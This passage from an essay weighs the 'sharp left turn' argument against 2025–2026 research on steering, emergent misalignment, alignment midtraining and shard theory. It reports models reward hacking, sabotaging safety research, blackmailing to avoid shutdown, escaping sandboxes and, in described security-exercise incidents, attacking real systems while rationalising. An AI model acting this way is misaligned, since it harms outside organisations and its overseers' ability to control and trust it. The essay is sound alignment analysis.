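where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. Good estimates save a great deal of time. If *h* is the straight-line distance, the goal is simply an input. A robot at (0, 0) estimates that a charger at (3, 4) is 5 squares away, and if someone changes the target to a kitchen at (6, 8), the same formula gives 10. But *h* could instead be a table of distances to the charger that the robot learned by experience. The table would probably be more accurate, since it takes account of walls, but it would be no use for finding the kitchen.

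Critics expect trained AIs to rely heavily on shortcuts of the second kind. One commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about winning. Someone who wanted it to have as many pawns as possible instead could keep the search, but would have to replace its method of judging which positions are promising and its table of solved endgames. Another commenter points out that no AI can compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, in which case most of the intelligence is in how it generates them.

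Wentworth replies that some methods produce shortcuts automatically for any goal. For example, the straight-line estimate comes from solving an easier version of the maze with the walls removed. He also points to a colleague who has had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, calm down neighbours at a party and ship books abroad before Christmas, and who didn't need a different brain for each task.

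This holds for errands, but the colleague presumably did them all for much the same reasons, such as keeping a job and helping a community. Wentworth thinks someone with complete access to a human brain could probably retarget its search, though the result would be quite unlike a normal person. His critics would say that people are much better at pursuing some things, such as status, than others, such as making enormous cubes of iron. An AI with a new goal might likewise keep most of its abilities in principle but take a long time to become good at using them.

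### Character traits in language models

Anyone can give a language model a new goal, in one sense, by typing a new instruction. The same model will argue competently for or against a proposal. But the sharp left turn argument is about what a model will do regardless of its instructions, such as whether it deceives people or accepts shutdown. Changing that behavior usually requires changing the model itself.

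Researchers can do so with a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it displays a trait, such as flattery, and while it doesn't. The vector *v* is the difference between the two averages. As the model writes, they replace its activity *h* with

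*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

Steering a model can leave its general ability almost unchanged or reduce it severely. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that steering a model's moral judgments lowered its MMLU score by 1–3 points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of making Llama-3.3-70B more honest kept its score within about 3 points of normal, while another lowered it by 16. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports the largest drop of the three: steering a small Llama model to sound more "educational" lowered its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, which is close to guessing.

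A loss of ability may only mean that the edit was clumsy. Being educational is presumably compatible with knowing things. The two honesty results also differ greatly, although the trait and the model are the same, and the more damaging method pushed on ordinary text that needed no correction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the model did worse on MMLU the harder it was steered towards "evil", but this doesn't establish that evil goals make a model less capable, because the steering itself may have done the damage.

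Small losses in ability scores can also be misleading. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that adds the vector while a model is learning from examples of a bad trait, so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself. They applied it to hallucination, the habit of making things up, in three models. As they increased the steering, MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points and the text stayed coherent. But on HarmBench, a test of how often a model complies with harmful requests, the rate fell by 39 to 85 points, including a drop from 91.2% to 6.3% in one model. The models still made things up at least 70% of the time.

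The edit therefore affected refusals far more than the trait it was meant to change, and the usual ability test did not detect this. Part of the explanation may be that the examples of hallucination had weakened the models' refusals and the vector prevented some of that damage. Even so, these traits don't seem to be independent. A flattery vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and scores on different safety tests moved in opposite directions on the same model.

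Traits don't seem to have a single location either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced flattery in two models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role vectors were 68% as effective as a vector made to reduce flattery in one model and 98% as effective in the other, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. The paper notes that different directions don't prove different mechanisms, and it didn't test general ability.

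The test also requires results that hold across many situations, because a real change of goal should have consistent effects. Steering often doesn't. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model had to summarise texts or write emails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a vector had a strong effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others.

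Researchers may be editing the wrong thing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared two ways of redirecting an agent in a simple grid world. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly affected what it chose to do, while editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive it would be had much less effect. Researchers can therefore find information in a network without finding what controls the network's behavior.

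### Looking for safety in the weights

Persona vectors change a model's activity as it runs, whereas safety training changes its weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested whether safety training changes a distinct part of the weights in five open models. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and training moves the list in some direction. The paper compared each model's weights before and after safety training and picked out the main directions in which they had moved. If these directions were specific to safety, ordinary training, such as training on mathematics, should move the weights little along them.

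Training on mathematics made heavy use of the safety directions. Changes along these directions improved mathematical ability more than equally large changes along random ones, and they also did more to make a model harmful when the training data was harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, and removed the part of the change that lay along the safety directions. This made the models less harmful, but no more so than removing random directions did, and it reduced their mathematical ability more. Any change along the safety directions seems to have a large effect. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

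The study rules out a simple kind of separation, where safety has its own set of straight-line directions, but a more complicated kind could still exist. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites this result alongside research that did find safety-critical regions, some as small as individual neurons. The two are compatible, since a neuron can be essential for refusing a request and also have other functions. The 2026 paper proposes rearranging the weights so that safety and new tasks use different parts.

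### Separation by design

Other researchers build separation in from the start of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by AE Studio and Anthropic that did this with dangerous knowledge. The researchers added small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trained on virology, for example, the virology module learned from the text more often than the general weights did. Deleting the module afterwards removed most of what the model had learned about virology.

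A model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The team could switch modules on and off to make it perform about as well as any of five models trained separately on different selections of data. Its general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on all the data. The method worked at every size the team tried, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

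This is the reverse half of the test again, since an ability disappears and the rest stays, but here the rest is skill at predicting other kinds of text. Roland and colleagues list training such a model to follow instructions as an open problem, so their models had no trained aims to preserve. It would also be hard to do the same for goals. Virology papers are easy to recognise, but a goal can affect how a model handles any subject, and no set of documents contains only that goal.

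If developers have to train separation in, that is some evidence that it is absent by default. If ordinary training put virology in its own compartment, developers could find the compartment and empty it. Roland and colleagues tried a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Further training on the subject restored nearly all of the knowledge, so the method had apparently only suppressed it.

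However, a compartment could exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Another of the team's results suggests that networks tend to keep subjects apart once they have separate modules for them. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data and left every module switched on, the relevant modules still learned much more from that data than the others did. Virology also shares a lot with the rest of biology, so it may be harder to isolate than a goal would be. The need for special training is therefore evidence against clean separation of knowledge in ordinary models, but only weak evidence against separation of goals.

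### Removing a restraint

People can remove the safety training from open models with little loss of ability. This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because people can change a behaviour that doesn't have its own region of the weights, just as a person can stop swearing without having a brain region used only for swearing.

This result matters more to the sharp left turn argument than most of the steering results, because the AI in Soares's story also loses a restraint and keeps its skills. It shows that this can happen in real models, but not that those models have a separate part that holds a goal. Nobody has replaced one long-term aim with another. A model that no longer refuses requests still does roughly what it did before, which is what its user asks, but with fewer exceptions.

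Refusal is also an unusually easy restraint to separate from skill. A model that declines to answer a chemistry question isn't doing any chemistry, so it can stop declining without relearning the subject. The habit of checking with operators during a long project may be much harder to separate. People also remove refusal from open models on purpose, whereas Soares predicts that restraints will fail without anyone trying to remove them.

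## How far alignment training carries over

Soares expects restraints to fail by themselves, partly because he thinks skill has an attractor well and alignment does not. Researchers can already test some of this by training a model to behave well or badly in one kind of situation and measuring how it behaves in others.

### Knowing what is good and acting on it

Soares may have the comparison backwards, as there are reasons to expect alignment to carry over further than capability. One comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model is often a small component attached to a much larger network, yet it seems to work better on unfamiliar material than the language model that writes the answers. Judging is easier than producing in many other areas too. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and small children know what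 they want long before they can get it. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model can learn about them from ordinary text, which is much less help in learning to run a complicated project in the real world.

Caution is another advantage. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad and avoid it. It will miss some opportunities but do little harm. Nothing similar works for ability, because a chess player who can't find the best move won't find it by assuming every move is bad.

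These are good reasons to expect AIs to understand human values, but Soares's prediction is about what motivates them. A reward model doesn't ensure that an AI is motivated by those values, because it scores the AI from outside and usually only during training. An AI that optimises hard for a high score may also find bad answers that the reward model overrates. And caution protects people only if the AI recognises its own uncertainty and cares about the harm.

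A model can know a set of rules, claim to prefer them, and still not follow them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed this in an invented shipping business where a model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the ship that the charter required was also the most profitable choice. On new cases where the charter and profit pointed to different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The model still knew the charter, and in conversation it claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

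In CoinRun, changing 2% of the training levels was likewise enough to redirect the agent, in that case towards the goal its developers wanted. When most of the training fits two goals equally well, a few examples that fit only one of them can decide which goal the system acts on, even if it knows a lot about the other.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior well outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in settings unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues got a similar effect by training a model to give bad medical advice. As expected, its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell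 by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores also fell by 0.36 on a test of general misalignment and by 0.27 on a test of whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models.

Learning to cheat can have the same effect. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program report a good result instead of improving the program. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on information about such tricks, then trained them with reinforcement learning in environments where the tricks worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

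MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread by instructing the model to misbehave during training. This is odd because the model still practises cheating. Presumably, an obedient assistant would also cheat when told to, so the practice no longer pushes the model towards dishonesty.

This reading relies on the idea, set out by Marks and colleagues in 2026, that a language model learns from its pre-training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, rewarding the assistant for bad code makes a careless or malicious character more likely, and such a character behaves badly in other ways too. Persona vectors, which strengthen or weaken a trait inside a model, fit this account.

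In 2026, Anthropic found the same pattern in a much more capable model. Its researchers deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then gave it a simulated security exercise that it could not complete honestly but could complete by attacking an outside company. The variant did so in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models they tested did.

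### Good behaviour that spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They generated conversations that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields from law to engineering. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about a supplement and can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. The assistant should withdraw the claim rather than invent another source. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, with these conversations as 5% of the data, and compared it with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

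The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently designed tests of alignment, safety and health. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points, which suggests it had learned more than how to behave in medical conversations. On programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat because they have no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When the team instead left health and science out of the added conversations, the model still got better at answering health questions.

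The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. The model trained with the original reward refused more often (24% of the time, compared with 13%), which could raise its scores on alignment tests. But among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It didn't lose ability either. Its score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 23% to 31%.

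The gains were smaller on the 16 tests built from real users' conversations. The model improved on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, so some of the larger improvement on the other tests may depend on their artificial style.

Good behaviour also seemed harder to undo after this training. When the team trained the improved model to give bad medical advice, its medical answers got nearly as bad as the earlier model's, but its score on tests of general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the earlier model. But the earlier model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so any kind of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

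Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a general factor of alignment, like the one in ability scores, and found a weak one. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between two alignment tests was 0.11. The first component explained 28% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% usually expected by chance. Epoch AI's median correlation between ability benchmarks was 0.73. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's models come from one developer and are probably more alike than the models in Epoch's data, but such a large difference fits Soares's view that abilities are connected in a way that alignment isn't. The health experiment counts against his view and is better evidence, because it changed behaviour in one field and measured the effect in others, which correlations can't do.

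### Actions and reasons

Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations depends heavily on what the training covers. Anthropic learned this when its Claude 4 models did badly on tests that put them in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as one where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of the problem to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools.

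This looks like a small version of the sharp left turn, since the models could act as agents but their good behaviour hadn't carried over to agentic tasks. But the cause was a gap in the training data, as in CoinRun. Developers were training models on a growing range of tasks and had not extended the safety training to match.

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar dilemmas only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. The team then produced new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both sets, so the larger drop seems to have come from the explanations.

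Examples that hardly resembled the test worked even better. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of such conversations improved Claude Sonnet 4's test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples did, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. While the conversations were being prepared, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

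Training on cases like the test can even be harmful, because it hides the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on cases like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

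*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how such documents can affect what a model learns afterwards. During midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, the team trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses as a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same taste as a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy's answers favored cheaper options in art and transport, while the second copy's answers on politics were more pro-American. The cheese conversations were compatible with either value, as Soares would expect, so which one each copy learned depended on the documents.

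The method also worked on the blackmail type of dilemma. Training on documents and then on example conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning but no documents reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with enough of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

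Models were less likely to twist safety rules when training explained the values behind them. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. More detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the values lowered it to 2%.

### Where the effect runs out

Developers want alignment training to cover situations that they can't demonstrate, such as a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. Baines and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained models on documents that covered all seven clauses of a charter, then on examples that demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, followed those five almost perfectly. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never trained on the charter documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.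 The benefit shrank further when the team removed documents that showed models obeying the two clauses and kept only those that described the clauses.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports even weaker effects. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained for reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference.

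This seems to conflict with what Kutasov and colleagues found, but the later training may explain the difference. After training on the documents, they used reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmless behaviour, so both stages pushed the model in the same direction. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a task that the model could solve equally well by pursuing profit or following the charter. After that training, the charter documents raised rule-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 when the model had learned the task from examples. Some models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning but still chose the profitable ship.

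Anthropic's own view became less optimistic over the year. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers also had not dealt with misbehaviour by agents in general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

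### Models that acted on real systems

The incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 happened in a setting its tests had not covered. In four cases, Claude models taking part in security exercises gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic identified recklessness, as the models kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, as they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

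In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier part of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic also reran the episode from several points with clearer signs that it was not a simulation. Mythos 5 then mentioned possible harm more often, but its behavior changed little until the evidence became unambiguous.

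Mythos 5 could evidently judge the evidence better when it had no task that depended on the answer. So it isn't enough that judging is easier than producing, because the task can distort the judgment. But the incident doesn't match Soares's story very well either. In his story restraint fails while beliefs stay accurate, but Mythos 5's restraint failed and its beliefs were also biased.

Soares could reply that this false belief did not make Mythos 5 any less effective. An attack works equally well whether or not the attacker thinks the target is real, so training put little pressure on the model to correct the mistake. However, Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and could not identify a root cause.

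The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. These models had restraints against attacking outsiders, but whether they took effect depended on details of the situation.

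In its audits before release, Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since simulated similar exercises, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one. More encouragingly, adding alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training.

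### What carries behaviour across

In these models, good conduct learned in medical conversations and a habit of writing insecure code both affected behavior in other areas, which would not happen if the models were bundles of isolated skills.

If a general planner had a separate utility function *U*, changing *U* would affect its behavior in every situation at once. Real training affects some situations more than others. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as though part of its restraint were tied to the name Claude. Learning to cheat at programming made models more likely to sabotage research, which is surprising if the core that learns new skills is separate from values.

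So something does help alignment carry over, probably the associations between traits that a model learns from human writing. People who admit doubt about a diagnosis tend to be honest about other things, so a model that learns to admit such doubt also becomes somewhat more honest elsewhere. This weakens Soares's claim that alignment has no well of its own. But the same associations also spread bad behaviour, so they don't by themselves move a model towards what its developers want. Because training in some situations affects behaviour in others, good training is more valuable, but mistakes in training also do more harm.

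### Tests on present models

Soares would not count the successes against his prediction. He expects alignment training to pass its tests until an AI is general enough to be dangerous, as in the OpenMind story, and experiments on weaker models can't show whether it still works after that.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes a more detailed argument of this kind in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), although he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. Developers can spot and correct today's failures because the models write out their bad reasoning and people can still check what they do. Hubinger expects this to become harder as models outgrow human understanding and get better at recognising tests.

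Hubinger also sees a risk if training works by selecting a character. A weak model would imitate a superintelligence badly, so reinforcement learning will favour a more modest character. As models improve, imitating a superintelligence starts to earn more reward. A misaligned character of that kind could hide its aims much better than one that resorts to blackmail, a behaviour he thinks models copy from fiction about AIs. If he is right, a gain in ability could change which character training selects, and the old character's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

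His greatest concern is reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company. These tasks reward a model for gathering resources and power, and enough training on them might produce an agent with stable goals of its own. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%, and in November 2025 he thought developers had done little of this training. Models have since worked alone for much longer. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, but Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

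Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, objected in a December 2025 talk that pessimists who took the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a warning should also learn something from the chatbots that have behaved well. He added that imperfect carry-over need not be catastrophic. An AI with odd motives will behave oddly on some unfamiliar inputs, he argued, but disaster requires it to fail on the inputs that matter, and to fail by seeking power. The 2026 incidents illustrate the difference, since the models did real harm in an unfamiliar situation but were still trying to finish an exercise.

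Soares's view would gain support if models behaved worse in unfamiliar situations as they became more capable. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved better in Anthropic's simulations. These included coding tasks in which Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. This is only mild evidence against Soares's view, because Mythos 5.1 may not have reached the threshold at which he expects the failure.

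## What follows if there is no separable core

The models of 2026 seem to consist of many parts that different skills share, and how well they behave depends a lot on the situation. If far more capable AIs are also like this, with no core whose goal could change while its abilities stayed the same, Soares's prediction might still come true, because several of his premises don't involve a core. But it would be a weaker prediction, with different warning signs.

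### Shard theory

The fullest account of such an AI is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed as a theory of human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, summarises the proposal in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In their account, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, the person develops a habit of thought that becomes active around friends and favours spending time with them. Pope and Turner call this habit a shard, and they think human values are made up of shards. David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, applies the idea to anything that learns by reinforcement, including AI models.

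A shard differs from an entry in a utility function in that it affects behavior only in some contexts. Pope explained this on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, using the host Daniel Filan's example of someone who keeps Oreos out of sight. If this person had one fixed value for eating an Oreo and another for being fit, they could weigh the two whether or not the packet was on the table, and hiding it would be pointless. Hiding it makes sense if the liking for Oreos becomes active only when one is in view. The influences active during planning then keep the person away from the situation that would activate a competing influence.

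Shards also mix values with skill. Pope thinks they affect both which plans occur to a person and which plan the person picks, though he leaves open whether the same shard does both. Coming up with good plans is a large part of capability. If an AI thinks of elegant solutions because it likes elegant code, removing the liking would also remove the ability.

Filan objected that he is a vegan, so an abstract principle governs what he orders from a menu. Pope answered that the context for a shard can be a thought as well as a sight, so shards can steer reasoning about principles too. This makes the theory compatible with sophisticated minds but also hard to refute, since almost any behaviour fits if a context can be almost anything. The clearest support comes from small systems, such as the maze network that often went to the cheese when it was nearby and otherwise headed for the corner.

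Pope also points to language models that contain several versions of the same concept. Researchers have found models that internally represent whether one sentence logically implies another. When they trained such a model further to classify pairs of sentences, it sometimes relied instead on how many words the sentences shared. A model that did this scored perfectly in training but failed on unfamiliar pairs, even though it already represented logical implication.

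None of this shows that a shard-based AI would be good. Pope says as much: people have shards, and some people are evil.

### The premises in four kinds of system

The table below applies the seven premises to the general planner, the foxlike reasoner whose wishes influence its beliefs, Drexler's AI services, and a capable AI made of shards, used here instead of the cat.

| Premise | Planner | Foxlike reasoner | Services | Shard-based AI |
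|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corrects bad beliefs but not every bad goal | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds for each service | Holds |
| One structure underlies skill in many domains | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails, though skills overlap |
| Many kinds of training produce that structure | Possible | Possible | Has not happened | Has not happened |
| Gains in ability leave the goal open | Holds | Weakened | Holds, but people supply the goals | Weakened |
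| Nothing equally strong pulls the goal towards the intended one | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A capable planner does better if it avoids shutdown | Holds | Holds | Rarely applies | Applies where the AI plans |
| Planning overrides restraints and leaves abilities intact | Holds | Half holds | Fails | Restraints may fail one at a time |

Soares's conclusion, as he words it, follows only for the planner, but the foxlike reasoner is nearly as dangerous. A single mechanism produces its skills, so they carry over together, and the reasoning it uses to design experiments also applies to its off switch. If its restraints failed, its beliefs would probably shift too, and it might become worse at some things. That is little comfort, because Claude Mythos 5's biased beliefs did not make its attack on real systems any less effective. The danger therefore depends more on whether one mechanism produces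 the skills than on whether that mechanism can be separated from goals.

Most of the premises do not apply to Drexler's services. A service that designs a chip and then stops has little reason to avoid being switched off, and no single planner controls all the services. The main risk is that people will give them harmful tasks, which is serious but is not a sharp left turn. However, someone could put a general planner in charge of the services, and the combined system would then count as a planner.

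It is less clear whether the argument holds for a shard-based AI. Training can leave such an AI with the wrong values, as the sentence-pair example suggests. It can also plan, and when it does, it may work out that being switched off would spoil the plan. But nothing ensures that its skills generalize to a new field together, or that the same planning competes with all its restraints. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls it "predictably the case" that alignment will fail to generalize when capabilities do. This failure could be likely in a shard-based AI, but there is much less reason to call it predictable.

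A review of Soares's post on LessWrong also describes the sharp left turn as a claim about the mechanisms that might produce very general capabilities, not simply the observation that capabilities generalize more than alignment does. That observation can be right even if the claim about mechanisms is wrong.

Whether anything pulls an AI's values towards the intended ones is an open question in every column. Pope is more hopeful than Soares here. He points out that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, even though they learn from very different data and evolution can hardly have prepared human brains for blindness. He takes this as a sign that a learning process can reach similar values by different routes. But blind people share innate drives and a human upbringing with sighted people, and an AI has neither.

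### Two reasons from 2026

Some defenders of the view that capabilities generalize further than alignment don't rely on a core. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gave two main reasons for this view in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), which he wrote at Goodfire AI.

One reason is that almost any training rewards ability. Engineers never fully understand their training environments, because labels contain errors, programs have bugs, and AIs find strategies that nobody considered. Bushnaq argues that ability can develop despite these mistakes. If a team meant to teach a model about the weather but accidentally trained it on the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would know less about the weather than planned but still know more overall than before. Even cheating takes ability if the program that checks the model's answers is hard to fool.

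Alignment is more sensitive to these mistakes, since an AI with the wrong aims may score highest. Bushnaq imagines an AI with something like human empathy working through ten million calculus problems. It might spend some time wondering whether this was the best thing it could be doing, or what its overseers thought of it. An AI with stranger aims that never wondered would do slightly better, so training would favour it. Similarly, human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. So trainers can select against the aims they want even while they are watching.

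This half of the argument needs no core. A bundle of skills would learn to flatter from raters who like flattery, and so would a planner. The half about ability does need some unity among skills, because reading the Spanish Wikipedia makes a model better at chemistry only if the two tasks have something in common. They probably do, but Cheng and colleagues found that such transfer can be narrow. The benefits also depend on which tasks can be checked during training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing.

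Bushnaq's other reason is that capable agents notice and fix their errors but have no comparable reason to fix their values. Suppose a model has accidentally learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. It relies on this habit in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. Without any help from its trainers, the model looks for the fault, finds the bad logarithm, and recalculates it without the habit.

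Suppose that training meant to make the model nice has also given it a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this, but no simulation goes wrong. It might drop that desire, but it might equally drop the niceness or combine the two into a new trait. It would choose according to its present desires. Bushnaq compares this to people who feel a rush of adrenaline in a mathematics test and try to calm down because they want to do well, but who are not troubled that contraception defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex.

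A bundle could also correct its errors in this way, one field at a time, because the feedback comes from the world. Code with a syntax error fails to compile whether or not a single mechanism wrote it. The AI does need to be able to trace faults in each field, so a general reasoner would probably correct itself faster and in more fields. Where feedback is slow or absent, neither kind of AI gets much help from it.

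The other half, about values, is more interesting in a bundle, since its values can disagree. A shard for honesty might be active when the AI thinks about its habit of flattery, and might lead it to give up the habit. Pope expects something like this to help. He thinks developers needn't reproduce all of human morality in an AI if they can make it want to stay a good AI, which he thinks is far simpler to learn. Networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes. "Always be honest" is such a rule, while "be honest unless this person won't notice" depends on small details of each case.

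Filan objected that which rule looks simple depends on how the rules are described. If "do whatever people will rate highly" is taken as the simple rule, then honesty is the rule that needs exceptions, for the cases in which people would rate wrongly. Pope had no decisive answer. He agreed that training pushes an AI towards highly rated behaviour, but expected the AI to repeat the kinds of thinking that had earned good ratings rather than pursue ratings themselves.

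Bushnaq allows that an AI might want to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to put that desire into the AI cleanly enough for it to dominate its other desires. His argument about values therefore also applies to a shard-based AI. Such an AI might improve its own values, but only if some of them were already good and had an effect at the right moment.

### Kumar's list

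*Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (Ramana Kumar, 2022) lists nine arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment and seven against, and Byrnes refers his readers to it. Two of the nine are versions of the capability-core argument, much as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it.

At least four of the remaining arguments don't need a core:

- The world gives steadier feedback on beliefs than any training gives on motives.
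- Researchers have already built systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.
- The laws that govern the world are simpler than the things people value.
- Companies will put more work into capabilities, which bring in more money early on, and data about the world is cheaper than data about human preferences.

These arguments are weaker than the ones about a core. They suggest that alignment will tend to lag behind capabilities, and a determined developer could address most of the problems they describe, for example by paying for more data on preferences.

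One objection on the list is that alignment needs only a pointer to things the AI already knows. For example, training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, but training it further to summarise texts cost thousands. But a single pointer works best in an AI with a goal that someone can set. If the AI is instead a bundle of skills, developers would have to redirect many of them, and some might keep their old direction. So this optimistic argument relies on separability at least as much as Soares's pessimistic one does.

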